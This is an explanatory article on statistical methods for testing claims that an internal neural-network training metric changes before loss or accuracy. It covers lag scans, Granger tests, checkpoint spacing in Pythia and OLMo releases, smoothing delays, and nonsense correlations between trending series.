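# Testing claims that one training metric changes before another: lag scans, multiple comparisons and checkpoint spacing

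## What it means to say that one training metric leads another

A neural network learns through a long series of small updates to its weights, called steps. Researchers track its progress with the loss, the error score that training reduces, and with accuracy on examples held out of training. Many also record an internal metric, such as the effective rank of a representation (roughly, how many independent directions the network's internal activity uses). Some claim that the internal metric leads, meaning that it changes before loss or accuracy does.

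Golwala (2026) makes a claim of this kind in *ILDR*. Golwala trained small transformers on arithmetic modulo 97 and tracked ILDR, which is how far apart the average internal representations of different answers lie, divided by how widely examples with the same answer scatter around their average. Across eight random seeds, ILDR passed 2.5 times its step-3,000 value an average of 950 steps before held-out accuracy passed 95%. The lead ranged from 500 to 1,300 steps, with measurements taken every 100 steps.

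People want such results for two reasons. The first is early warning. AI laboratories would like notice before a model acquires a new ability, and *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) treats the lack of such notice as a safety problem. Golwala used the ILDR threshold to decide when to stop training early, which saved 18.6% of the steps on average, but accuracy at the stopping point ranged from 7.1% to 99.3% depending on the seed. The second reason is that an internal change that comes first may cause the change in accuracy, and Golwala argues for something close to this.

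Induction heads are parts of a transformer that look up an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, found that these heads form in the same stretch of training (roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens) in which models abruptly get better at using earlier text. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but succeeds on new data only much later. They looked for metrics that "precede and are causally linked to" the jump in performance on new data. Precedence and a causal link need separate evidence, and precedence can mean several things.

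### Event order, peak lag and incremental prediction

A run is one training of a network from one random seed, the number that sets its starting weights and the random draws of its data. The researcher takes measurements at checkpoints, and the checkpoint spacing Δ is the number of steps or tokens between consecutive checkpoints. Each run yields two series of equal length: the internal metric $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and the outcome $y_1, \dots, y_n$, usually loss or accuracy.

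Event order compares the event times of two series, the metric and the outcome. The researcher sets a criterion for each series, and its event time is the first step at which it meets that criterion. The lead time is the outcome's event time minus the metric's. Golwala's figure of 950 steps is a mean lead time.

The choice of criteria can decide whether a metric leads or lags. Suppose a metric climbs in a straight line from 0 to 1 between steps 1,000 and 9,000, while accuracy jumps from 0 to 1 at step 5,000. With a criterion of 0.2, the metric's event falls at step 2,600, so the metric leads by 2,400 steps. With a criterion of 0.8, the event falls at step 7,400, so the metric lags by 2,400. Real runs show the effect too. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, found that the log-probability of the right answer crosses its midpoint 3 to 15 times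 earlier than accuracy crosses 50%. Golwala did fix the 2.5 threshold beforehand, on a separate seed.

The order of two changes also doesn't establish whether they are related. Any two curves that both cross a line will cross in some order, barring a tie. Agreement over eight seeds is unlikely to be luck, but two unrelated processes with different typical speeds would also agree over eight seeds. An order found in one setting does not necessarily hold in another. When Golwala put 50% of the possible inputs into the training set instead of 30%, the lead fell to zero, and at 40% ILDR crossed its threshold 500 steps *after* accuracy did (one seed each). *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026) reports the opposite order for another internal metric, the rank of the embedding (the network's table of vectors for its input symbols), which shrinks at least 10,000 steps after accuracy rises.

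A metric that reliably changes before another may still be useless as a warning. Nanda and colleagues tracked restricted loss, the loss that remains when the network's output may use only a few chosen frequencies. It starts to fall while ordinary test loss is still flat, thousands of epochs (passes through the training data) before test performance jumps. But the chosen frequencies are those of the finished network, so nobody could have computed this version of the metric during the run, and Nanda and colleagues say they cannot predict when the transition will come. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, grokking remains the setting where researchers have demonstrated progress measures most completely.

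Peak lag is calculated from the whole of both series. It is the shift $k$, in checkpoints, that gives the largest correlation in absolute value between the two series, out of all the shifts in some range. It need not agree with event order. For the ramp and the jump, recorded from step 0 to step 10,000, the peak lag is zero because both curves are symmetric about step 5,000. The same pair of curves therefore supports a lead, a lag or neither.

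A metric with a positive peak lag may still add nothing to a forecast, because the outcome's own history may already contain the same information. A metric can also be strongly associated with the outcome but change only shortly before it. In 30 runs of a small language model, Howe compared an internal precursor with a simple threshold on the loss. Both predicted the order in which the runs would acquire an ability equally well, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (across runs, not across lags). The precursor gave a median of 975 steps' notice, while the loss threshold gave 50.

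Incremental prediction means that past values of $x$ improve the forecast of $y$ beyond what $y$'s own past provides. The usual check is the Granger test, which the economist Clive Granger proposed in 1969. It fits the regression

$$y_t = a + \sum_{i=1}^{p} b_i\,y_{t-i} + \sum_{i=1}^{p} c_i\,x_{t-i} + e_t$$

where $p$, the lag order, is the number of past values of each series and $e_t$ is the error. It then compares the fit with that of the same regression without the $x$ terms. The null hypothesis, the statement of no effect that a test tries to reject, is that every $c_i$ equals zero.

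Rejecting the null hypothesis means that, in a linear model with this lag order, the metric's past values contain information about the outcome's next value that the outcome's own past values don't. A peak lag can't show this. But the test only covers prediction one checkpoint ahead, averaged over the run, so it doesn't give a lead time. A metric could pass the test and still cross its threshold after accuracy does.

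### Why none of the three shows causation

Suppose a hidden variable $z$ acts on $x$ after two checkpoints and on $y$ after four, while $x$ has no effect on $y$. Then $x_{t-2}$ and $y_t$ both reflect $z_{t-4}$, so the past of $x$ improves the forecast of $y$. *Estimating Granger Causality with Unobserved Confounders via Deep Latent-Variable Recurrent Neural Network* (2019) uses this case to explain spurious Granger results, but it also undermines the other two claims, because a burst in $z$ will typically push $x$ over its threshold first and put the peak lag at two. Many things in training could act as $z$. For example, a change in the learning rate (the size of each update) affects nearly everything one can measure in a network. Olsson and colleagues raise the same concern about their own finding, since a model that learns to combine its layers might gain induction heads and other ways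 of using context at the same time.

Granger's original definition was stricter than the two-series test named after him. As *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) recounts, Granger required that $x$ improve the forecast given all other information in the universe. The test comes close to testing causal structure when the regression includes every relevant variable, but two columns from a training log are far from meeting that condition. *Re-examining Granger Causality with Causal Bayesian Networks and Reichenbachs Principles* (2025) tries to make the method usable for causal work, yet still concludes that "temporal prediction alone is not causation".

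Better evidence comes from changing the internal feature itself. Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that induction heads could form more easily. The heads then formed earlier, and so did the improvement in using context. When they removed the heads from small trained models, most of that ability disappeared. Golwala instead raised or lowered the learning rate or the weight decay (a constant pull of the weights towards zero) when ILDR crossed its threshold, and grokking came earlier or later depending on the change. Reducing weight decay moved the mean grokking step from 5,567 to 16,267. But Golwala manipulated ILDR only through the optimiser, and had no control group that got the same change at a time unrelated to ILDR. Nanda and colleagues had already found that networks with less weight decay take much longer to grok, so one would expect a delay whether or not ILDR plays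 any causal part.

### The cross-correlation function and its sign

The cross-correlation function gives the correlation of $x$ at time $t-k$ with $y$ at time $t$, for each lag $k$. Its usual estimate from $n$ checkpoints is, for $k \ge 0$,

$$r_k = \frac{\sum_{t=k+1}^{n} (x_{t-k}-\bar{x})(y_t-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{n}(x_t-\bar{x})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{n}(y_t-\bar{y})^2}}$$

where $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the means of the full series. For negative $k$ the formula is the same, with the sum in the numerator running over $t = 1, \dots, n+k$. A lag above zero pairs an earlier $x$ with a later $y$, so **$k > 0$ means that the internal metric leads the outcome**. To turn a lag into steps, multiply by Δ.

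Software and textbooks use different sign conventions for the lag. *Vector Time Series and Spurious Correlation* (Kushnarev) follows the convention above, as does *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories* (Xu, 2026), which reports peak lags and Granger tests for the same pair of metrics. In R, however, `ccf(x, y)` correlates $x$ at $t+k$ with $y$ at $t$, according to the R Project's *Auto- and Cross- Covariance and -Correlation Function Estimation*, so a lead of $x$ shows up at *negative* $k$. A user complained about this in a message to the R developers, *ccf documentation bug or suggeston (PR#9393)*, and noted that no fixed convention exists. Misreading the sign makes a lagging metric look like a leading one. A quick way to check the convention is to feed the function a series and a delayed copy of it and see on which side the peak appears.

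The formula uses one mean for each whole series and one correlation for each lag. That makes sense if the series are stationary, meaning their mean, variance and autocorrelation (the correlation of a series with its own earlier values) do not change over time. Hitchcock's *Relationships between Two Time Series* adds that the covariance between two series must depend only on the lag between the values. Raw training curves usually break these conditions because loss falls and accuracy rises during training. They are also autocorrelated, since each value is close to the one before.

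### One lag by hand

Here are eight checkpoints of two made-up series without an obvious trend. The means are 5 for $x$ and 10 for $y$.

| Checkpoint $t$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_t$ | 5 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| $x_t-\bar{x}$ | 0 | 2 | −1 | −3 | −2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| $y_t$ | 11 | 12 | 10 | 12 | 9 | 7 | 8 | 11 |
| $y_t-\bar{y}$ | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −1 | −3 | −2 | 1 |

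For $k=2$, pair the deviation of $x$ at checkpoint 1 with that of $y$ at checkpoint 3, then 2 with 4, and so on up to 6 with 8. The six products are 0, 4, 1, 9, 4 and 1, which add up to 19. The squared deviations add up to 28 for $x$ and 24 for $y$. So

$$r_2 = \frac{19}{\sqrt{28 \times 24}} = \frac{19}{25.9} \approx 0.73$$

With checkpoints 100 steps apart, that is a correlation of 0.73 at a lead of 200 steps. The correlation is below 1 even though, from checkpoint 3 onwards, the deviations of $y$ exactly match those of $x$ two checkpoints earlier. The shift leaves only six of the eight pairs in the numerator, while the denominator still uses all eight points. This pulls the estimate towards zero as the lag grows.

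The same arithmetic for the other lags from −3 to 3 gives:

| Lag $k$ | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $r_k$ | −0.39 | −0.54 | −0.42 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.19 |

The correlation peaks at lag 2, with a value of 0.73. A common rule for testing the null hypothesis that two series are unrelated treats any value beyond $\pm 1.96/\sqrt{n}$ as significant at the 5% level, provided that the series have no autocorrelation. For eight points the limit is 0.69, so 0.73 just exceeds it, though the approximation behind the rule is rough for so short a series.

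But the peak is the largest of the seven correlations in the table, so a limit meant for one lag chosen in advance does not suit it. The family-wise error rate, which is the chance of at least one false positive in a set of tests, is $1-0.95^7$, or about 30%, for seven independent tests at the 5% level. Correlations at neighbouring lags are not independent, so the true rate will differ.

### The order of work

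A lead claim is best tested in a fixed order, because a failure at an early step can make the later ones pointless. The first step is to check that the checkpoints are close enough together to resolve the claimed lead, since no statistic can recover it if they aren't. The second is to deal with trend and autocorrelation, which can make unrelated curves look tightly linked. Only then should the lags be scanned, over a range chosen beforehand and with a correction for the number scanned. The peak should be compared with a null distribution built from series that keep their own shape but are no longer linked to each other. If the peak passes this test, a Granger test can check whether the metric improves predictions made from the outcome's own past. The last step is to repeat the whole comparison over several runs, because all the checkpoints from one seed count as a single run, however many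 there are.

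## Working out how precisely the checkpoints can time a change

A checkpoint shows whether a series has met its criterion by that step, but not exactly when. If accuracy is 90% at step 5,000 and 96% at step 5,100, it passed 95% somewhere in between. A researcher who records the event at step 5,100 has rounded the true time up by up to 100 steps. A lead time is the difference between two rounded times, so it may be too long or too short.

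### The interval around a lead

Suppose the metric first meets its criterion at checkpoint $i$ and the outcome at checkpoint $j$, and let $s_i$ be the training step of checkpoint $i$. The true event times $T_x$ and $T_y$ then satisfy

$$s_{i-1} < T_x \le s_i, \qquad s_{j-1} < T_y \le s_j$$

The lead, $T_y - T_x$, is shortest if the metric changed as late as these limits allow and the outcome as early as they allow. It is longest in the opposite case. Therefore

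$$s_{j-1} - s_i < T_y - T_x < s_j - s_{i-1}$$

With even spacing Δ and an observed gap of $k = j - i$ checkpoints, this becomes

$$(k-1)\Delta < T_y - T_x < (k+1)\Delta$$

If checkpoints are 100 steps apart, a gap of 0 checkpoints means that the lead is between −100 and 100 steps, so the order is unknown. A gap of 1 means that the lead is between 0 and 200 steps, so the metric did change first, but possibly by a single step. A gap of at least 2 is needed to show that the lead exceeds 100 steps.

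All this assumes that each series crosses its criterion once and stays across. Real series are noisy, and a stray value can shift the measured time of an event by several checkpoints. In the grokking runs of *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), the networks sometimes dropped back below the 0.95 criterion long after they had grokked. Billa guards against brief crossings by counting an ability as acquired only when accuracy stays at 50% or more for three consecutive checkpoints. Billa saved checkpoints every 100 steps up to step 10,000, every 500 up to step 50,000 and every 2,000 after that, so the rule requires accuracy to hold for 200 steps early in training and 4,000 steps late. It also dates the event to the first of the three checkpoints, although someone watching the run could not confirm it until the third.

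### Rounding error and averaging over runs

The interval gives the worst case, and the typical error is smaller. If an event is equally likely to fall anywhere between two checkpoints, its rounding error has variance $\Delta^2/12$. If the errors of the two events are independent, their variances add up to $\Delta^2/6$. One measured lead then has a standard error of $\Delta/\sqrt{6}$, or about $0.41\Delta$, which is 41 steps for a spacing of 100 steps. The average error in the lead is zero because the researcher rounds both events up by the same amount on average.

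Averaging over $R$ runs reduces the error to $\Delta/\sqrt{6R}$, but only if the rounding errors differ from run to run, which requires the event times to vary by about one checkpoint spacing or more. Suppose that in every run the metric changes within 5 steps of step 1,090 and the outcome within 5 steps of step 1,110. With checkpoints every 100 steps, every run records 1,100 for the metric and 1,200 for the outcome. The measured mean lead is then 100 steps with no spread, however many runs are averaged, while the true lead is about 20.

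One remedy is to start each run's checkpoint grid at a random offset between 0 and Δ. In this example, a checkpoint would then fall between the two events in about one run in five. The measured lead would be 100 steps in those runs and 0 in the others, which averages to the correct 20.

Golwala's eight leads differed by as much as 800 steps, or eight times the checkpoint spacing. This much variation suggests that the rounding errors differed between runs. If so, rounding adds only about 14 steps to the standard error of the mean lead. The shortest lead was recorded as 500 steps, so it must have been longer than 400, and the order holds in all eight runs if the crossings are clean.

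### What public checkpoints show about induction

Results from public checkpoints usually can't be averaged over several runs because, as Howe points out, a public suite has one run per configuration. Howe probed five models from Pythia, a family of language models that EleutherAI released with their checkpoints, and then two generations of OLMo, a family from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). The internal metric was the highest previous-token score among the heads in the early layers. This score measures how strongly a head attends to the token just before the current one. Induction heads rely on a head that does this, so Howe calls it the precursor. The capability was copying, measured by how much better a model predicts random text when the text repeats, in nats (2 nats means a probability about 7.4 times higher). In the OLMo sweep, Howe counted the precursor as present at a score of 0.10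 and the capability as present at 2.0 nats.

In Pythia, the precursor was already at 0.37 after 1.07 billion tokens, while the copying advantage was 0.022 nats. At the next checkpoint, around 2.1 billion tokens, the advantage was 9.7 nats. The table below gives the lead that each set of checkpoints supports. The only other fact it uses is that the precursor can't have formed before training began.

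| Models | Precursor present, capability still below criterion | Capability present by | Lead in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (five models) | 1.07B | 2.10B | More than 0, less than 2.10B |
| OLMo-1 | 8B | 12B | More than 0, less than 12B |
| OLMo-2 | 1B | 21B | More than 0, less than 21B |

The order is the same in all three families, which is evidence that the precursor forms first. The length of the lead is nearly unknown. Howe describes the OLMo results as "ordinal leads" of 8→12B and 1→21B tokens. In the second case, the actual lead could be much shorter than 20 billion tokens, because the precursor might have appeared just before the 1B checkpoint and the capability just after it.

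A researcher can lower the upper limits by finding the last checkpoint without the precursor. For instance, if a Pythia model's precursor was still below 0.10 at 0.54 billion tokens, the lead can't exceed 1.56 billion tokens.

The OLMo-1 order also depends on the criterion. The copying advantage had already reached 0.71 nats at 8 billion tokens, so a criterion of 0.5 nats would count the capability as present at that checkpoint too. In OLMo-2, the capability was much more clearly absent at the 1B checkpoint, where the advantage was −0.14 nats.

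All five Pythia models acquire the capability at the same checkpoint, which Howe reads as consistent with the training configuration setting the timing. But the previous checkpoint came at about half as many tokens, so the five true event times could differ by a factor of nearly two. In Howe's seed experiments, the event times differed by a factor of only 1.31, and variation of that size could easily fall between two Pythia checkpoints. Howe acknowledges that checkpoint spacing limits the precision of the Pythia event times.

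Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training* could now be used to narrow the OLMo-2 interval. It is a second run of the first 37,000 steps of the 1B-parameter model, saved every 1,000 steps, or roughly every 2.1 billion tokens. Howe used public models of at most a billion parameters, so this is presumably the same model. The second run starts from the same weights as the first but isn't identical, because large training jobs are not fully deterministic. A finer event time from it would therefore belong to a closely related run, not the original. The two runs can be compared directly at steps 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000.

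### Uneven grids

Pythia's checkpoints are unevenly spaced. *Pythia* (2023), the paper that introduced the suite, reports checkpoints at step 0, at powers of two from 1 to 512, and then every 1,000 steps. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) counts 154 checkpoints, which matches this schedule: 1 at the start, 10 at powers of two, and 143 at multiples of 1,000 up to step 143,000. At 2,097,152 tokens per step, Howe's two Pythia points are steps 512 and 1,000. These are consecutive checkpoints, so the release has no finer data on this transition.

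On this grid, a lag of one checkpoint can be 1, 256, 488 or 1,000 steps. A cross-correlation at lag 1 sums over all of these pairs as if they were the same number of steps apart. Howe gives the precursor's leads in Pythia as 1 to 8 stages. If a stage is one released checkpoint, then 1 stage before step 1,000 is step 512, and 8 stages before it is step 4. The 8-stage lead is therefore only about twice as long in steps as the 1-stage lead (996 against 488).

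Using only a subset of the checkpoints can make the timing even less precise. For the 7B-parameter OLMo-2, *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses checkpoints whose step numbers roughly double from 1,000 to 512,000, followed by closely spaced checkpoints near the end of training. Neighbouring checkpoints are between 646 and 256,000 steps apart.

The simplest fix is to use an evenly spaced part of the grid. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) drops Pythia's early checkpoints at powers of two for this reason and keeps step 0 and every thousandth step up to 95,000. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (Wang, Tang and Qi, 2026) also uses checkpoints 1,000 steps apart. This spacing works for slow changes late in training. For induction, it would remove the evidence of a lag, because the precursor and the capability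 would both first appear at step 1,000 and the gap would be 0.

Checkpoints need not be evenly spaced to bound event times, because the general inequality uses the actual steps. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) examined ten checkpoints of each of three models, spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. In OLMo 1B, induction heads formed between the checkpoints at 10 billion and 23 billion tokens. Attention sinks, which are heads that attend mostly to the first token regardless of the text, reached half of all heads between the checkpoints at 117 billion and 264 billion tokens. The lead is therefore between 94 billion and 254 billion tokens, and the second event took between 5 and 26 times as many tokens as the first. Xu's estimate of a 10- to 20-fold separation in OLMo 1B and OLMoE is compatible with the OLMo 1B data, but those data are also compatible with a much wider range.

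The same paper reports that an effective-rank measure of each sampled induction head was raised "at or before" the checkpoint at which the head formed. This includes cases where both changes first appear at the same checkpoint, and in those cases their order is unknown.

If each checkpoint comes at $r$ times the step of the one before, a gap of $k$ checkpoints means that $T_y/T_x$ lies between $r^{k-1}$ and $r^{k+1}$. For example, if the steps double each time, a gap of 1 means that the outcome could have changed at any point from just after the metric did to four times the metric's step.

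Events can also happen before the first checkpoint. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) notes that the first OLMo checkpoint comes at 4 billion tokens, probably after induction heads have formed, since earlier work places their formation between 64 million and 3 billion tokens. Howe's OLMo-1 model was still below the copying criterion at 8 billion tokens, so that range doesn't hold for every model. In Xu's third model, OLMoE, induction heads were already present at the first public checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens, so the checkpoints show only that they formed sometime before then.

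### Interpolation and checkpoint labels

Some researchers interpolate between unevenly spaced checkpoints, drawing a line between neighbours and reading off values at even intervals. The added points contain no new information about timing. In Howe's Pythia data, copying goes from 0.022 nats at step 512 to 9.7 nats at step 1,000. A straight line between these values reaches 2.0 nats at about step 612, or at about step 587 if the step axis is logarithmic. These estimates differ only because they are based on different assumed curves, and the model could have crossed 2.0 nats anywhere between steps 512 and 1,000.

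Interpolation also makes a series look longer than it is. Pythia has 144 evenly spaced checkpoints, including step 0. Interpolating them to every 100 steps gives 1,431 points, which lowers the usual 5% significance threshold for a correlation, $1.96/\sqrt{n}$, from 0.16 to 0.05 even though interpolation adds no new measurements.

More measurements of the same run do help, and *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* describes a way to get them afterwards. The first pass of each training run logged summary figures every 100 steps without saving the network. A second pass from the same seed saved the weights at chosen steps and checked a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the weights) against the first pass. If the hashes disagreed, the program aborted the run. The method needs fully deterministic training, which Ai2's second OLMo-2 run didn't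 have.

Checkpoint labels need checking too. In *Stage clarifications*, on a discussion page for the 7B-parameter OLMo-2, Neelectric listed checkpoints at irregular steps such as 150, 600, 700, 850 and 2,150, and several missing multiples of 1,000. A developer replied that Ai2 has no strict rule of saving every 1,000 steps. Step numbers are safer to use than the token counts in the labels, which are rounded. Steps 600 and 700 are both labelled 3B, and step 150 is labelled 1B, although at about 4.2 million tokens per step the true count is nearer 0.63 billion.

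A more serious fault affects some copies of Pythia-2.8B. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) reports that the standard version contains files copied from the version trained on deduplicated data. *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (2026) found that the files for steps 16,000, 64,000 and 143,000 load identical weights. A metric computed from such files stays flat even though the network changed during training, so the analysis gives the wrong step for any event in that stretch. Hashing every checkpoint beforehand catches the problem, and *Lagged Coupling* recommends requiring it.

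### Delays from smoothing and windows

Training curves are noisy, so researchers often smooth them before looking for a change. A common method is the exponential average, which replaces each value $x_t$ by

$$m_t = \beta m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)x_t$$

where β, the decay, is between 0 and 1. A value from $j$ points ago has weight $(1-\beta)\beta^j$, so the average age of the data in $m_t$ is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{\infty} j(1-\beta)\beta^j = \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}$$

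Once it has settled, an exponential moving average that gives weight β to its previous value delays a steadily rising curve by about 9 points for β = 0.9 and 99 points for β = 0.99.

If a metric and accuracy rise together but a researcher smooths only accuracy, with β = 0.9, the metric will seem to lead by about 9 checkpoints, which is 900 steps if checkpoints are 100 steps apart. If the researcher smooths only the metric instead, it will seem to lag by the same amount.

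Giving both series the same smoothing removes most of the problem, but the delay at a threshold still depends on the shape of the curve. A sudden jump from 0 to 1, smoothed with β = 0.9, passes 0.5 after 6 points and 0.9 only after 21. A jump and a slow rise that cross a threshold at the same moment in the raw series can therefore cross it at different times after identical smoothing. It is safer to take event times from the raw series and handle noise with a rule such as Billa's three checkpoints.

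The smoothing delay is measured in points of the smoothed series. If the log has an entry for every step, smoothing with β = 0.9 delays the series by 9 steps, which hardly matters when checkpoints are 100 steps apart.

Averaging over a window causes similar shifts. An average over $W$ consecutive points describes the middle of the window, so if the researcher labels it with the last point's step, changes appear $(W-1)/2$ points late. If the researcher labels it with the first point's step, changes appear early by the same amount, and the average may start to move up to $W-1$ points before the change because it includes later data. For example, if the software logs training loss as an average over the last 100 steps, changes in the loss appear about 50 steps late.

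Some metrics are computed over a window of checkpoints. Wang and colleagues measure how well recent weight updates predict the next ones, using five checkpoints before a given point and five after it. In Pythia, those five later checkpoints cover 5,000 steps, so an abrupt change in the weights at step 50,000 can alter the metric's values from step 45,000 onwards. This isn't a problem in a retrospective study, which is how Wang and colleagues present theirs, but anyone comparing the metric with the loss could mistake the early shift for a warning. Xu also computes the metric in *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories* over a window of updates, so its timing needs the same check.

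Labeling a value with the middle step of its window removes the average shift in timing. But the value still includes data from after that step, so nobody could have known it then.

### Choosing the spacing and reporting the lead

The checkpoint spacing should be at most a third of the shortest lead worth claiming, so that lead has to be chosen before training. A lead of 900 steps, for example, calls for measurements at least every 300 steps. If the spacing is $\Delta$ and the true lead is between $m\Delta$ and $(m+1)\Delta$, the measured gap is $m$ or $m+1$ checkpoints. The lower end of the reported interval is then at least $(m-1)\Delta$, which is more than half the true lead when $m \ge 3$. If the spacing is as long as the lead, the lower end may be zero. Coarse sampling can also distort a Granger test if the influence acts in less time than the checkpoint spacing. Saving more often cannot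 remove the blur from a metric's own window. A metric with a window of 2,000 steps spreads a change over those 2,000 steps however often it is recorded.

When nobody knows when the change will come, recording the metric during the run uses fewer resources than saving the weights. Billa's effective-rank measure takes about one second per checkpoint on the smallest model. If the change probably comes early, the checkpoints can be closest together early in training. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* uses 30 checkpoints over a billion tokens, spaced every 1 million tokens from 1 million to 10 million, every 10 million up to 100 million, and every 100 million after that, with two extra before the first million.

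The results should include both event intervals as well as the lead. For example, if the metric met its criterion between steps 4,000 and 4,100, and accuracy did so between steps 5,000 and 5,100, the lead was between 900 and 1,100 steps. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) gives an interval of 315 billion to 839 billion tokens for when the 1B-parameter OLMo-2 begins to withhold a label that has appeared only once in the prompt. It also notes cases where something was already present at the first checkpoint.

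By the same standard, the lead of about 49,000 steps that Billa reports for Pythia-2.8B is much less exact. The effective rank had recovered by step 1,000. Accuracy on the logic task was 0% through step 10,000 and 24% at step 50,000. If the event is defined as the first accuracy above zero, the lead could be anywhere from 9,000 to 50,000 steps.

Sometimes a report should not claim that either metric led the other. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) followed 45 checkpoints of one OLMo-2 run and found that the number of retrieval heads rose as an internal measure of head activity fell, with a correlation of −0.75. It reports the association but not a direction, because the series are short and autocorrelated and come from a single run. The checkpoints were also about 86 billion tokens apart on average. If they were evenly spaced, two changes detected one checkpoint apart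 could have occurred anywhere from zero to about 170 billion tokens apart.

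## Allowing for trend and autocorrelation before reading any correlation

Two unrelated training curves will often correlate strongly. If each moves steadily in one direction, their correlation will be near 1 or −1. Even without a trend, autocorrelation means that 50 checkpoints provide far less evidence than 50 independent observations would. The usual limit of $\pm 1.96/\sqrt{n}$ doesn't account for trend or autocorrelation.

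### Nonsense correlations

Yule (1926), in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, compared the share of marriages held in the Church of England with the death rate in each year from 1866 to 1911 and found a correlation of 0.95. For 46 independent pairs from unrelated variables, the standard error of a correlation is $1/\sqrt{46}$, or 0.147, so 0.95 is more than six standard errors from zero.

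Yule argued that the correlation was a fluke that would vanish over a much longer record. Some of his contemporaries would have said that both series depend on time, but he disliked this explanation because time itself causes nothing. The standard error was wrong because its formula requires each pair of values to be unrelated to the pair before. Both series tended to fall steadily, so they broke this condition badly.

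Yule then took two sine waves a quarter of a cycle apart. Over a whole cycle their correlation is zero. Over a short stretch each wave is nearly a straight line, so the correlation is close to 1 or −1, depending on where the stretch falls. Yule calculated the correlations for stretches from a tenth to nine tenths of a cycle and found that, at every length, the values furthest from zero were the most common. A training run is much like a short stretch, because it typically contains one fall in the loss and one rise in accuracy.

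Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, measured how often this misleads a standard test. They simulated pairs of independent random walks, series in which each value is the previous value plus a random step, and regressed one on the other. With 50 points per series, the test found a significant relationship at the 5% level in 76 of 100 pairs. In a separate set of 100 pairs, the test statistic averaged 4.5 in absolute value, when it should have averaged 0.8. They estimated that the threshold for significance would need to be 11.2 instead of the usual 2. The false positive rate rose as they added more unrelated series to the regression, reaching 96% with five.

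The correlation between two independent random walks doesn't shrink toward zero as the walks get longer. Johansen (2007), in *Correlation, regression, and cointegration of nonstationary economic time series*, credits Peter Phillips with working out in 1986 what distributions these statistics approach as the series grow. Ernst and Huang (2023), in *Exact and asymptotic distribution theory for the empirical correlation*, quote a variance of 0.2405 for the correlation, or a standard deviation of 0.49, however long the walks are. Distance correlation, a measure that also detects curved relationships, doesn't shrink to zero either. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (2026) shows that it settles at a random value above zero.

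### Bartlett's formula and the effective sample size

Stationary series are better behaved, because the correlation between two independent ones does shrink towards zero as they get longer. It just does so more slowly than the usual limit implies. The statistician M. S. Bartlett began work on this problem in 1935. For two independent stationary series with autocorrelations $\rho_x(u)$ and $\rho_y(u)$ at lag $u$, the variance of the cross-correlation at any one lag $k$ is approximately

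$$\mathrm{Var}(r_k) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{u=-\infty}^{\infty}\rho_x(u)\,\rho_y(u)$$

The term for $u=0$ equals 1. If either series has no autocorrelation, all the other terms are zero and the variance is the usual $1/n$. The formula therefore gives a larger variance only if *both* series are autocorrelated.

The simplest model of an autocorrelated series is the first-order autoregression, $x_t = a\,x_{t-1} + e_t$, where $a$ is between −1 and 1 and the $e_t$ are independent random shocks. Its autocorrelation at lag $u$ is $a^{|u|}$. If $y$ follows the same model with coefficient $b$, the sum is a geometric series:

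$$1 + 2\sum_{u=1}^{\infty}(ab)^u = 1 + \frac{2ab}{1-ab} = \frac{1+ab}{1-ab}$$

so that

$$\mathrm{Var}(r_k) \approx \frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1+ab}{1-ab}, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = n\cdot\frac{1-ab}{1+ab}$$

Here $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective sample size, the number of independent points that would give a correlation the same sampling error.

With 50 checkpoints and $a = b = 0.9$, the product $ab$ is 0.81 and the variance is $1.81/0.19 = 9.5$ times as large as for independent points. The effective sample size is $50/9.5$, or about 5, and the standard error is $\sqrt{9.5/50}$, or about 0.44. The usual limit of ±0.28 is therefore 0.64 standard errors from zero. A normal variable falls outside that range 53% of the time, so about half of unrelated pairs would look significant at a single lag chosen in advance. The table repeats the calculation for other coefficients.

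| $a = b$ | Effective sample size ($n = 50$) | Standard error | Corrected 5% limit | Unrelated pairs beyond ±0.28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.14 | ±0.28 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 30 | 0.18 | ±0.36 | 13% |
| 0.8 | 11 | 0.30 | ±0.59 | 36% |
| 0.9 | 5 | 0.44 | ±0.86 | 53% |

Saving checkpoints more often helps to time an event more precisely, but it adds hardly any evidence that two slowly varying series are related. Halving the spacing raises $n$ to 100, but it also makes neighbouring values more alike, so the coefficient rises from 0.9 to $\sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.95$. The effective sample size is then $100 \times 0.1/1.9$, or 5.3, almost exactly the same as before.

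Smoothing adds autocorrelation, which makes spurious correlations more likely. An exponential moving average of independent values is a first-order autoregression with the decay β as its coefficient. Two metrics made of pure, unrelated noise would exceed the ±0.28 limit 5% of the time before smoothing. Smoothing both with β = 0.9 would raise that to about 53%.

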